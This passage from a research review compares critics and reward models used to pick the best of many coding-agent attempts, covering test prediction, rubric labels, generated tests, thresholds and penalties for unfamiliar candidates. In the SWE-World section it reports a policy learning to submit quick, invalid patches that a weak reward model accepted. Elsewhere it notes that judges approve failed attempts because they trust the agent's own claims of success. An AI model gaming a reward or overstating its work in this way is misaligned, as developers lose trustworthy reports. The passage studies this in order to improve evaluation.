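One of the test tasks concerned Sphinx, a program that generates documentation from Python code. A Python module can list its public names in a variable called `__all__`. If the list was empty, Sphinx documented everything in the module instead of nothing, because a condition treated an empty list like a missing one. The developers fixed the bug by changing that condition.

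The agent's patch instead added a check to a more general part of Sphinx, which then returned nothing for any object with an empty `__all__`. The patch passed the tests. A high-recall critic gave the attempt a fairly high score, but a high-precision critic gave it zero.

The strict critic judged the patch too broad because the general code also handles classes, so a class with an empty `__all__` would lose its documentation. It reached this conclusion even though its reasoning included the caveat that classes don't normally have this variable. It also quoted a version of the relevant function that doesn't match the real code in the developers' fix.

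The lenient critic noted that a file in the log looked the same before and after the change, which left it unclear whether the agent's own check had shown a repair. It then accepted the agent's claim that the fix worked. Its verdict was correct, but judges also approve failed web tasks by trusting the agent's claims. The strict critic's objection might matter to a maintainer, but the tests don't cover it.

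Across the 50 test tasks, with ten attempts each, the prompted high-recall critic and a high-precision critic selected about equally well but failed on different tasks. On some tasks, the high-precision critic scored every attempt zero, so the choice was random, while the high-recall critic identified the successful attempt. On others, the high-recall critic gave high scores to many failed attempts, while the high-precision critic identified the successful one.

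An invented example shows how these losses can cancel out. Suppose each of two tasks has one success among ten attempts. On the first, the strict critic scores all ten at zero and picks the success 10% of the time, while the lenient critic always picks it. On the second, the lenient critic gives the success and four failures the same top score, so it picks the success 20% of the time, while the strict critic always picks it. The strict critic averages 55% and the lenient one 60%, although their precision and recall are very different.

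When a strict critic rejects every attempt, the developer can run the agent again or hand the task to a person. A lenient critic gives this warning less often, so the strict one is the better choice when accepting a wrong patch would cause serious problems.

The critic trained with precision-weighted rewards was the best selector overall, and the one trained with balanced rewards did worst. When there were many attempts to rank, the high-recall and high-precision critics both did clearly better than the older critic, even though the older critic was at least as good at classifying single attempts. There were only 50 tasks, so small differences between the critics could be due to chance.

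Yangel and Polezhaev also tested the critics on two sets of attempts by new policies in an unfamiliar scaffold, which had different tools and a different format for the environment's replies. To their surprise, the older critic still selected better than chance on both sets. The precision-weighted critics did better still, but their lead was small on attempts by the more capable policy. On those attempts, the prompted model did no better than random selection.

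These results suggest that reasoning critics need less frequent retraining, but reasoning may not be the cause, because the older critic also differed in its base model and training method.

*Scalable Supervision for Software Agents via Patch Reasoning* (2025) describes another reasoning method, in which a model reads several patches for the same issue and identifies the correct ones. Its reward increases with the number of patches it classifies correctly. A model that judges one patch at a time can guess correctly half the time, and a correct guess gets the same reward as sound reasoning, but guessing correctly on every patch in a group is much less likely. The training data came from six attempts by Claude 3.7 Sonnet at each of SWE-Gym's 2,438 tasks, which gave 14,628 labelled patches before filtering.

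### Predicting a test report

The reward model in *SWE-World* predicts test results. It generates its reasoning, then a report of which tests pass and fail, and finally a 1 if all the required tests pass or a 0 if any fail. The score is the average of three such predictions.

The training set contained 21,000 examples from real test runs, half of them successes. A larger language model wrote the reasoning. It was given the true result and argued towards it as if it did not know the answer. A judge model then discarded arguments that were invalid or gave away the result.

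On SWE-bench Verified, selecting attempts with this model raised the success rate from 55.0% at k = 1 to 68.2% at k = 8. The two earlier reward models whose curves levelled off or fluctuated reached 59.4% and 59.6% on the same attempts.

This comparison was unequal because the test-predicting model's prompt contained the benchmark's tests, the developers' fix, and an analysis of the bug by another language model that had read both. The two earlier reward models scored only the trajectory. Someone using an agent on a new bug has no finished fix to supply, and someone who has the tests can usually just run them. The method is more useful for training agents on old issues, where the fix and tests exist but the software is hard to install.

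Even with this information, the 32-billion-parameter version judged only 75.4% of attempts correctly, and 22% of the attempts it approved had failed. *SWE-Master* reports that selection with a model of this kind raised another agent's success rate from 61.4% to 70.8% at k = 8, where Pass@8 was 76.2%. That is 64% of the possible gain, a higher share than in most other results, but running the real tests would have achieved all of it.

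The score is also coarse, since the average of three yes-or-no predictions has only four possible values. The published settings for selection include a sampling temperature of 0, at which a model gives nearly the same output every time. The three predictions may therefore provide little more information than one.

*SWE-World* tested the effect of reasoning in a fairer comparison between two versions of the reward model. Each version trained on 4,000 examples and had access to the developers' fix. The version that reasoned before answering was right 71.2% of the time, compared with 57.8% for the version that answered directly. Some of this gain may come from knowledge of code passed on by the larger model that wrote the training arguments.

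Reasoning also kept training stable when the reward model was used to train a policy. With the version of the reward model that did not reason, the agent's attempts became much shorter after about 20 steps, as the policy learned to submit quick, invalid patches that the reward model accepted.

### Learning from rubrics and users

Labels can also come from outside benchmark tests. In *A Rubric-Supervised Critic from Sparse Real-World Outcomes*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a critic on real users' conversations with OpenHands, a coding agent. They split 38,241 conversations into about 152,000 segments, each running from a user's request to the point where the agent finished.

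Few of these segments had a known outcome. The main measure was code survival, the share of lines written in a segment that were still there when the developers merged the final change. It was available for only 4% of segments, because the researchers usually could not link a segment to a particular code change.

To learn from the rest, they defined 24 rubrics, features that an observer can recognise from the conversation alone. Thirteen describe mistakes by the agent, such as misunderstanding the request, skipping tests or repeating a failed action. Nine describe the user's response, such as a correction or a request to undo the work, and two describe technical faults. OpenAI's o3 labelled every segment, and a 4-billion-parameter critic then learned to predict the rubrics and, where available, the outcome.

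On benchmark tasks, the rubrics for agent mistakes predicted failure well. Attempts with an incomplete implementation, too little testing, too little debugging or too little analysis succeeded 15 to 21 points less often than others. With real users, most of these differences almost disappeared. A request to undo the work was more informative, and attempts with such a request succeeded 13 points less often.

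The researchers tested selection on eight attempts at each task in SWE-bench Verified, four by Claude Sonnet 4.5 and four by Claude Opus 4.5. Selection can change the result only on the 148 tasks that had both successful and failed attempts. On those tasks, the critic's choice succeeded 73.8% of the time, compared with 57.9% for a random choice. This 15.9-point gain is equivalent to 4.7 points across all 500 tasks. That agrees with another of their tables, apparently for the full benchmark, in which selection raised the success rate from 73.2% to 77.8%.

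The next table shows the gain over random selection for five versions of the critic, on tasks with mixed outcomes. The three rubric versions differ in how they use code survival. One counts a segment as a success only if all its lines survived, another requires at least half to have survived, and the third predicts the share of surviving lines directly.

| Training | Sonnet alone, k = 4 | Opus alone, k = 4 | Both, k = 8 |
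|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark attempts only | +3.9 | −8.8 | −12.3 |
| User outcomes, no rubrics | +7.0 | −8.1 | +5.7 |
| Rubrics, all lines survived | +3.9 | +2.6 | +15.9 |
| Rubrics, at least half survived | +1.8 | −1.2 | +14.2 |
| Rubrics, share of lines | +1.8 | +0.4 | −12.3 |

Wang, Chen and colleagues conclude that rubrics make a critic more reliable across agents. The table supports this for Opus, where critics trained without rubrics did much worse than random selection. For Sonnet, however, the version without rubrics was the best.

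Much of the gain with both agents probably came from choosing between the agents rather than from recognising good attempts by either one. The best critic gained 14.8 points with four attempts drawn from both agents, but only 3.9 with four from Sonnet and 2.6 with four from Opus. The version that predicted the share of lines gained slightly with each agent alone but did far worse than random selection with both, which could happen if it usually preferred the weaker agent's attempts. The comparison is rough because the columns cover different sets of tasks. But for a developer who runs only one agent, the best critic would add little more than one point on the full benchmark.

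In an outside test by Zeng and colleagues, the OpenHands critic had an AUC of 0.486 on 500 attempts at SWE-bench Verified tasks, half of them successful. This is slightly worse than guessing. Wang, Chen and colleagues had measured 0.62 on their own attempts, so the critic's performance may depend on the agent or the format of the trajectories.

The method needs a product with many users and permission to learn from their conversations. Labelling is a smaller obstacle. At 17 seconds per segment, o3 would need about 700 hours to process the whole collection, but the work can run in parallel. The trained critic takes about one second per segment.

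### Failures that leave no trace in the record

Yangel and Polezhaev examined cases in which a high-precision critic was confident that a failed attempt had succeeded. They found the mistake partly justifiable every time. In one case, the agent had to make a function argument optional in the web framework Django. It changed the function, and the change passed the agent's own test script. But the benchmark's tests used a wrapper, a second function that calls the first, which was in another file and needed the same change.

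The agent never searched for the wrapper, so nothing in the trajectory showed that it existed. The critic could have caught the failure only by rejecting every attempt in which the agent had not searched the whole project for related code. That rule would also have rejected most of this agent's correct attempts. In the other cases, the agent had also made and tested a reasonable fix, but the fix was too specific or the agent had missed something elsewhere in the code.

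Attempts like these can be within the training distribution. They look like successes because the agent did what successful agents usually do. If 80% of attempts with such a record succeed, even a perfectly calibrated reward model that reads only the record will score them all 0.8, including the failures. More data, retraining or longer reasoning can't help it tell the failures from the successes, because they look identical in the record.

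A reward model that can read the rest of the code could catch some of these failures. Zeng and colleagues built one, called Dockerless, which writes two to four questions about a patch, such as whether it could break other parts of the project. For each question, a separate agent searches the code without running it and reports what it finds. The model then scores the patch using the answers. This took up to about 180 seconds per attempt, or 7% of the total time.

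Dockerless reached an AUC of 0.810 on SWE-bench Verified attempts, compared with 0.667 for the DeepSWE reward model. In one case, a correct patch for the plotting library matplotlib looked quite different from the developers' fix. The DeepSWE model scored it 0.035, while Dockerless confirmed that it covered both axes of the plot and scored it 0.996.

Dockerless reached an AUC of 0.783 without any questions, so most of its lead did not come from searching the code. Using more than four questions brought no improvement. Dockerless also receives the developers' fix, which probably explains part of its advantage and makes it unsuitable for new bugs in its present form. Zeng and colleagues tested it as a filter for training data and as a reward for reinforcement learning, but not as a selector among repeated attempts, so its rate of high-scoring errors at larger k is unknown.

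For the failures they examined, Yangel and Polezhaev suggest adding the missing information to the record, either by having the agent test its own work more thoroughly or by running the patch before choosing it.

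## Running tests, limiting k and penalising unfamiliar candidates

Running a patch before choosing it requires tests, and the agent has no access to the benchmark's tests. A developer can use the project's existing tests, known as regression tests, to check that a patch hasn't broken anything. A language model can also write reproduction tests, which should fail on the original code and pass once the bug is fixed. In *R2E-Gym*, Jain, Singh and colleagues (2025) selected patches with both kinds of test and then combined the tests with a reward model.

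### Generated tests and a reward model together

The coding agent, a fine-tuned 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-Coder, solved 34.4% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified in a single attempt. When it made 26 attempts per task, at least one succeeded on 64.4% of the tasks. A second agent, trained to write tests, read the project's existing tests and produced a script of ten new ones for each issue. The reward model was a 14-billion-parameter YES/NO model.

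Selection by tests alone kept the patches that passed the most regression tests, then picked the one among them that passed the most generated tests. It reached 43.7% with 26 attempts, and the reward model alone reached 42.8%. Both methods levelled off early, at about 30% of the possible gain.

Selection by running tests levelled off because the tests often couldn't separate correct candidates from incorrect ones. On most tasks, fewer than 20% of the generated tests gave different results for the top-ranked correct and incorrect patches. Many tests passed on the original code, so they did not reproduce the bug. Others failed even on the developers' fix, mostly because the tests themselves were faulty. A few were toxic, meaning they passed an incorrect patch and failed a correct one. On a small number of tasks, up to 10% of tests were toxic.

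The reward model rarely produced ties, but Jain and colleagues argue that it relied too much on the agent's account of its work. In one failed attempt at a sympy task, the passages the model attended to most included the agent's remark that the fix worked. Their retraining experiment only partly supports their argument. Removing the agent's thoughts from the model's input lowered the success rate from 42.8% to 41.4%, while keeping only the patch lowered it to 37.6%. The actions and the environment's responses therefore seem to matter more than the thoughts.

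The combined method works in four steps:

1. The reward model scores every attempt, and only the n highest-scoring ones stay in.
2. Among these, only the patches that pass the most regression tests stay in.
3. The generated tests rank the remaining patches by the number of tests passed.
4. The reward model's score breaks ties. It lies between 0 and 1, so adding it to the number of tests passed never outweighs a whole test.

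In this invented example, n is 4 and only patch B is correct.

| Patch | Reward model score | Regression tests passed | Generated tests passed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | 120 | 7 | loses in step 3 |
| B | 0.80 | 120 | 9 | selected |
| C | 0.70 | 118 | 10 | removed in step 2 |
| D | 0.60 | 120 | 9 | loses the tie in step 4 |
| E | 0.15 | 120 | 10 | removed in step 1 |

The reward model alone would have picked A, and the tests alone would have picked E.

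Jain and colleagues also measured what each part contributes.

| Selection among 26 attempts | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Reward model alone | 42.8% |
| Regression and generated tests alone | 43.7% |
| Reward model and regression tests | 47.4% |
| Full method, with generated tests from Agentless | 48.8% |
| Full method, without the cut to the top n | 49.8% |
| Full method | 51.0% |

The full method achieved 55% of the possible gain. It solved about 37 more tasks than the tests alone and 41 more than the reward model alone, which is too many to be noise. The last three rows differ by only 5 to 11 tasks, and those differences are less certain. More than half of the improvement over the reward model came from the regression tests, which projects usually already have.

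Writing more tests may also be a better use of compute than making more attempts. Going from 16 to 21 coding attempts raised the success rate from 47.6% to 48.4%, while five extra runs of the test-writing agent, which usually take less compute, raised it to 49.3%. The difference between the two results is only four or five tasks.

The combination works because a failed attempt has to get past two different checks. In the minimal model with p = 0.30 and q = 0.02, best@32 would rise from 52% to 88% if tests caught four out of five high-scoring errors and passed every correct patch. Real tests will catch fewer errors if they share the agent's mistakes. For example, the test-writing agent may misread an ambiguous issue in the same way as the coding agent, and its tests would pass the wrong patch.

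The gain may also be smaller for stronger agents. In Shum and colleagues' comparison, selecting by tests clearly helped the weakest policy but not Max.

### Wrong patches that pass

Even when the tests run correctly, some wrong patches pass them. Let p be the chance that an attempt is correct and e the false-positive rate, which is the chance that a wrong attempt passes. If every correct attempt passes, the share of passing attempts that are wrong is

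(1 − p)e / ((1 − p)e + p).

Take e = 10%. On an easy task with p = 80%, 80% of all attempts are correct and 2% are wrong but pass, so 2.4% of passing attempts are wrong. On a hard task with p = 5%, 5% of all attempts are correct and 9.5% are wrong but pass, so 66% of passing attempts are wrong.

Making more attempts doesn't change these shares. It only makes it more likely that something passes. Iyengar derives the exact success rate when the agent makes k attempts and the selector picks at random among those that pass:

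success rate = (a/s)(1 − (1 − s)^k),

where a is the chance that an attempt is correct and passes, and s is the chance that it passes at all. For the hard task, a = 0.05 and s = 0.145.

| k | Correct patch selected | Wrong patch selected | Nothing passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0% | 9.5% | 85.5% |
| 4 | 16.1% | 30.5% | 53.4% |
| 16 | 31.7% | 60.2% | 8.2% |
| Very large | 34.5% | 65.5% | 0% |

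With a pass/fail check, the success rate therefore rises to a/s and stays there, whereas picking the highest score produces a falling curve. But on this task, each additional correct patch comes with almost two wrong ones, where the developer would otherwise have known that the agent had failed. If a wrong patch does as much harm as a correct one does good, it is better not to attempt the task.

*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) gave an early demonstration that limiting the number of attempts can help. A model kept writing short Python functions until one passed a benchmark's original tests, and a much larger set of tests then checked whether it was correct. A correct solution scored 1, and a wrong one incurred a penalty. With a penalty of 4, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four Llama-3.1 and Code Llama models, even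 with free compute. Some weaker models could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o, however many attempts they made.

Solutions found late were also more likely to be wrong. Stroebl and colleagues think this is because the model solves easy tasks within a few attempts, so the tasks still unsolved after many attempts are mostly hard ones, where a high share of passing solutions are wrong. The likelihood of error rose steeply for Llama-3.1-70B but gradually for Code Llama, and the researchers found no clear reason for the difference.

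Iyengar repeated the comparison with 17 models and found that e rises with ability, from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o. This is consistent with the finding that weak models' passing solutions are wrong more often, because weak models produce more wrong solutions. If a weak model has p = 10% and e = 1.5%, 12% of its passing solutions are wrong, compared with 3% for a strong model with p = 90% and e = 31%.

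In *Mining or Synthesis?*, Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026) had people check maths solutions that an automatic verifier had accepted, and grouped the problems by how many attempts the model needed before the verifier had accepted some solutions and rejected others.

| Evaluator | 2 attempts | 3–4 attempts | 5–8 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 28.0% | 35.0% | 49.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 11.8% | 18.4% | 24.4% |
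| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 6.7% | 9.5% | 12.6% |

The figures show the share of accepted solutions that each evaluator marked as wrong. The two language models' ratings showed the same trend, but the models marked only about a quarter to a half as many solutions as wrong as the experts did, so a language model is a poor replacement for the experts in this kind of check.

The formula predicts a steeper rise than the measured one. If one attempt in m passes, the share of passing attempts that are wrong is (m − 1)e/(1 − e). With e = 5%, this is 5% at m = 2 and 37% at m = 8. The measured share also rises, but it starts much higher and less than doubles, so e must differ between problems. A developer therefore couldn't use a single false-positive rate to predict how reliable a late success is.

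### How strict the check should be

A developer can turn a reward model's score into a pass/fail check by setting a threshold. Iyengar tested thresholds on attempts by the R2E-Gym agent, using its reward model to accept or reject each patch. The selector picked at random among the accepted patches, and a task counted as failed if no patch was accepted. With one attempt per task, a threshold of 0.5 lowered the success rate from 32.5% to 25.1%, because it rejected almost a quarter of the correct patches and there was no other attempt to use instead.

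The best threshold therefore depends on the number of attempts. Iyengar's planning method, SPLIT, uses labelled attempts at half of the tasks to estimate how hard the tasks are and how often the reward model accepts correct and wrong attempts. It then calculates the expected success rate for each option and picks the best. For the coding agent, SPLIT used no threshold with one attempt, a lenient one with two, and a stricter one with four or more.

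On the other half of the tasks, SPLIT's choices were on average 0.33 points worse than the best choice in hindsight, compared with 2.62 points for a fixed threshold of 0.5 and 3.58 for random selection. SPLIT did this well only when it allowed the reward model's accuracy to vary between tasks, and a version that assumed the same error rates on every task lost 2.36 points. The experiment used real agent trajectories, but only one agent, one reward model and at most 16 attempts.

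Asking several judges about the same attempt is another way to make a check stricter, but it helps only if their errors differ. Iyengar compared one judgement with the majority vote of nine, each from a randomly chosen language model. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, the majority vote raised the success rate by 4.8 points with 64 candidates. On maths problems from MATH-500, it raised the share of correct answers accepted from 93.1% to 95.5%, but also the share of wrong answers accepted from 50.7% to 53.4%. The success rate there hardly changed because the judges tended to accept the same wrong answers.

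With a pass/fail check, an agent can also stop as soon as one attempt passes. A later passing attempt is no more likely to be correct, so stopping doesn't lower the success rate. In Iyengar's simulations with programming contest problems, stopping early saved 5–25% of the compute. The same rule doesn't suit a selector that picks the highest score, because a later attempt may score higher than the current one.

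### Stopping before the curve falls

Yano and colleagues turned their theory of competing maximum scores into a stopping rule for selection by the highest score. Without knowing which candidates are correct, the rule estimates n*, the approximate number of candidates at which the highest score among incorrect candidates reaches the highest score among correct ones.

After each new candidate, the rule fits a mixture of two normal distributions to all the scores so far. It treats the distribution with the higher mean as the successes and the other as the failures, and puts their means and standard deviations into the formula for n*. Sampling stops when the failures have the larger spread and the number of candidates is at least 32 and has reached the estimated n*. The rule then returns the highest-scoring candidate. The minimum is 32 because the theory's approximation is still off by 3–4% at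 that size.

Yano and colleagues tested the rule on answers to maths and programming problems, mainly with RAMO, the reward model whose curves fell most often. On problems where the curve eventually fell, stopping early gave higher accuracy than ordinary best-of-k selection and needed far fewer answers. On the other problems, stopping early saved compute but did not improve accuracy, as expected, because more answers would have helped there.

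The rule has no published test on agent trajectories, and its minimum of 32 candidates makes it nearly useless for current coding agents, which rarely make more attempts than that. In the earlier example with a failure spread of 2, n* is about 7, and the success rate has already dropped from 72% at k = 8 to 59% at k = 32. The rule would stop at 32, preventing the further drop to 38% at k = 128 but not the earlier one. The developer could recover the earlier loss by selecting from a random seven of the 32 attempts, but this would waste the other 25.

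Lowering the minimum would make the estimates unreliable. The mixture has five unknowns: two means, two standard deviations and the share of successes. If 2% of attempts are high-scoring errors, 32 attempts include none 52% of the time, so the rule must estimate the risk of such errors from the spread of ordinary failures, which works only if the scores are close to normally distributed. The rule also relies on each task having both successes and failures. If an agent fails on every attempt, the mixture still splits the scores into two groups and labels one successful.

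For agents, it may be simpler to measure Best@k on past tasks with known results and use the k that gives the highest score. This needs labels, and it gives every task the same k even though hard tasks benefit from more attempts.

### Not always taking the highest score

Another approach keeps a large number of candidates but gives up the rule that the highest score always wins. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, developed an algorithm of this kind called InferenceTimePessimism. It gives each candidate y with score R(y) the weight

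w(y) = max(0, (R(y) − λ)/β).

The developer chooses β, and the algorithm sets λ so that the candidates' average weight is 1. The algorithm never selects candidates that score below λ. It goes through the candidates in random order, accepts each with a probability proportional to its weight, and stops at the first one accepted. Increasing β shifts selection from nearly always taking the highest-scoring candidate to choosing nearly at random.

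The minimal model shows why this can help. Suppose 2% of attempts are high-scoring errors scoring 1.0, 30% are successes scoring 0.8, and 68% are ordinary failures scoring 0.1. With β = 0.1, λ is 0.5 and the weights are 5 for a high-scoring error, 3 for a success and 0 for an ordinary failure. The algorithm then returns an error 0.02 × 5 = 10% of the time and a success 0.30 × 3 = 90% of the time, after examining five candidates on average.

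This method's success rate stays at 90% however many candidates there are, whereas best-of-k selection with the same scores peaks at 80.5% and then falls towards zero as k grows. The rate does vary with β, and is 56% at β = 0.01 and 77% at β = 0.3. Calibration also affects this method directly, because it uses the size of the scores, while best-of-k selection uses only their order.

Huang and colleagues assume that the reward model has a small mean squared error ε² on the policy's ordinary outputs. Best-of-k selection can make an output up to k times as likely, so it can multiply this error by up to k. Their bound on the loss from reward model errors therefore grows as √(kε²), while the loss from having too few good candidates shrinks as k grows. In InferenceTimePessimism, the number of candidates sets the compute and a separate parameter, β, limits how far selection can favour rare outputs,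 so the guarantee doesn't get worse as k grows.

They tested the algorithm on maths and science questions with up to 8,192 candidates. The table shows the percentage change in accuracy compared with a single answer from Phi-3-Mini. The figure before the slash is for InferenceTimePessimism, and the one after it is for best-of-8,192.

| Questions | OASST | Gemma-RM | Llama-RM | ArmoRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
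| GSM8K | +0.9 / −5.6 | +5.6 / +4.1 | +12.0 / +12.1 | +12.4 / +13.1 |
| MMLU (maths and chemistry) | −0.7 / −5.6 | +14.3 / +7.6 | +24.5 / +25.4 | +21.1 / +16.2 |
| MATH | +3.4 / +3.3 | +18.4 / +15.4 | +41.5 / +41.7 | +26.7 / +21.7 |

InferenceTimePessimism did better in eight of the twelve cases and never did worse by as much as one point. However, the error margins overlap in every case except GSM8K with OASST, the smallest reward model. The comparison also favours the new algorithm, because the researchers used the best β for each case but left k fixed at 8,192.

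Choosing k well may achieve about as much. Huang and colleagues show that when every answer is either right or wrong, best-of-k selection with the right k gets close to the best possible result. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, extend this to answers of varying quality. They measure a selector by its win rate, the chance that its pick is better than an ordinary answer, and a reward model by how often it ranks two ordinary answers in the wrong order. By these measures, best-of-k with a well-chosen k is optimal, while InferenceTimePessimism can be arbitrarily worse than another regularised method that they propose.

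But Sriraman and Block also prove that best-of-k selection can get worse when k is too large. Their method prevents this by penalising selection rules that make some outputs much more likely than they are under the policy. A developer who can measure the right k therefore has little reason to use a more complicated rule, though the protection may still help developers who can't.

Neither paper tests agents, and the guarantee would be weak for current reward models. Jain and colleagues' reward model classified 71.8% of attempts correctly. If each error is a score on the wrong side of 0.5, its squared error is at least 0.25, so the mean squared error ε² is at least 0.282 × 0.25, or about 0.07. For pass/fail tasks, the guarantee limits the shortfall from a perfect result to roughly √(ε²/p). With p = 0.34 this is 0.45, so the guarantee would allow a success rate 45 percentage points below perfect,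 even before including its unknown constants. The algorithm might do much better in practice, but only an experiment could show that. The experiment would be easy to run, since it needs only stored attempts with their scores and test results.

### Subtracting a penalty for unfamiliar candidates

InferenceTimePessimism treats two candidates with the same score alike, even if one is ordinary and the other is unlike anything in the reward model's training data. *From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) instead lowers the scores of unfamiliar candidates. Its method, called caution, adapts a reinforcement learning technique that rewards an agent for exploring situations it can't yet predict, but uses that signal as a penalty instead of a reward.

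The method trains a small second network, the predictor, on ordinary answers by the policy. For each answer, the predictor has to reproduce the reward model's internal features, which are the numbers in one of its middle layers. It learns to do this well for typical answers and tends to do badly for unusual ones. The selector then picks the candidate with the highest value of

R(y) − λ‖P(y) − T(y)‖²,

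where T(y) are the reward model's features, P(y) is the predictor's guess, and λ now sets the strength of the penalty. Training the predictor needs prompts and sampled answers but no labels. Calculating the penalty takes about as much compute as scoring the candidate.

Yu and colleagues trained the predictor on GSM8K problems and tested it with answers from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, scored by OASST. The table gives the highest accuracy at any k, followed by the accuracy at k = 512.

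| Selection by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 79.3% → 71.5% | 11.5% → 8.5% | 17.3% → 1.7% |
| Penalty alone | 81.3% → 80.3% | 13.6% → 11.9% | 22.9% → 22.1% |
| Reward model minus penalty | 82.6% → 81.1% | 12.3% → 10.1% | 18.5% → 11.0% |

The penalty removed most of the decline on GSM8K and raised the peak by 3.3 points. It also helped on the other two sets, although the predictor had never trained on them. On both of those sets, picking the most familiar answer and ignoring the reward model worked best.

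This result reflects OASST's weakness as much as the penalty's effect. OASST is a small, older reward model, and its choices on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of varied reasoning problems, were right only 1.7% of the time at k = 512. The published examples suggest that formatting was part of the problem. Out of 1,000 answers, OASST ranked first a long, wrong one that ignored the instruction to end with the result in a set format. With the penalty, that answer dropped to 996th, and a short, correct answer in the right format rose from 976th to first. A simple format check might have produced some of the same gain.

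The reward model's features seem to matter. When the predictor learned to reproduce them, accuracy at k = 512 reached 81.0% at the best penalty strength, compared with at most 74.9% when it learned to reproduce the output of a random network. Larger predictors halved the prediction error but gave slightly lower accuracy. Yu and colleagues attribute this to the larger predictors reproducing the features of unusual answers too well.

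Shum and colleagues and Nebius explain their falling or uneven curves by out-of-distribution attempts. Caution is the most direct response to this problem, but Yu and colleagues tested it only on single answers. Applying it to the attempts behind those curves would also test the explanation. If the explanation is right, the wrongly selected attempts should have large prediction errors, and penalising those errors should remove the decline.

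The penalty can help agents only if high-scoring errors look less familiar than successes, and some don't. The failed Django patch that Yangel and Polezhaev describe came from an attempt that looked like an ordinary success, so the penalty would not stop it from being selected.

The penalty can also remove successful attempts, because the predictor learns from all of the policy's answers, right or wrong. If an agent solves a task once in 20 attempts, the typical attempt is a failure, and the one success may look unfamiliar because the agent did something it rarely does. A strong penalty would then remove the only successful attempt. Training the predictor only on successful attempts might reduce this problem, but that requires test results to identify them.

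Penalising unfamiliar candidates is also harder when trajectories are long, because much of their text is source code that the agent happened to open. If the whole project is unfamiliar, the penalty rises for every attempt at the task and the ranking barely changes. But if one attempt opens an unusual file and another doesn't, their penalties may differ for reasons unrelated to whether either patch is correct.
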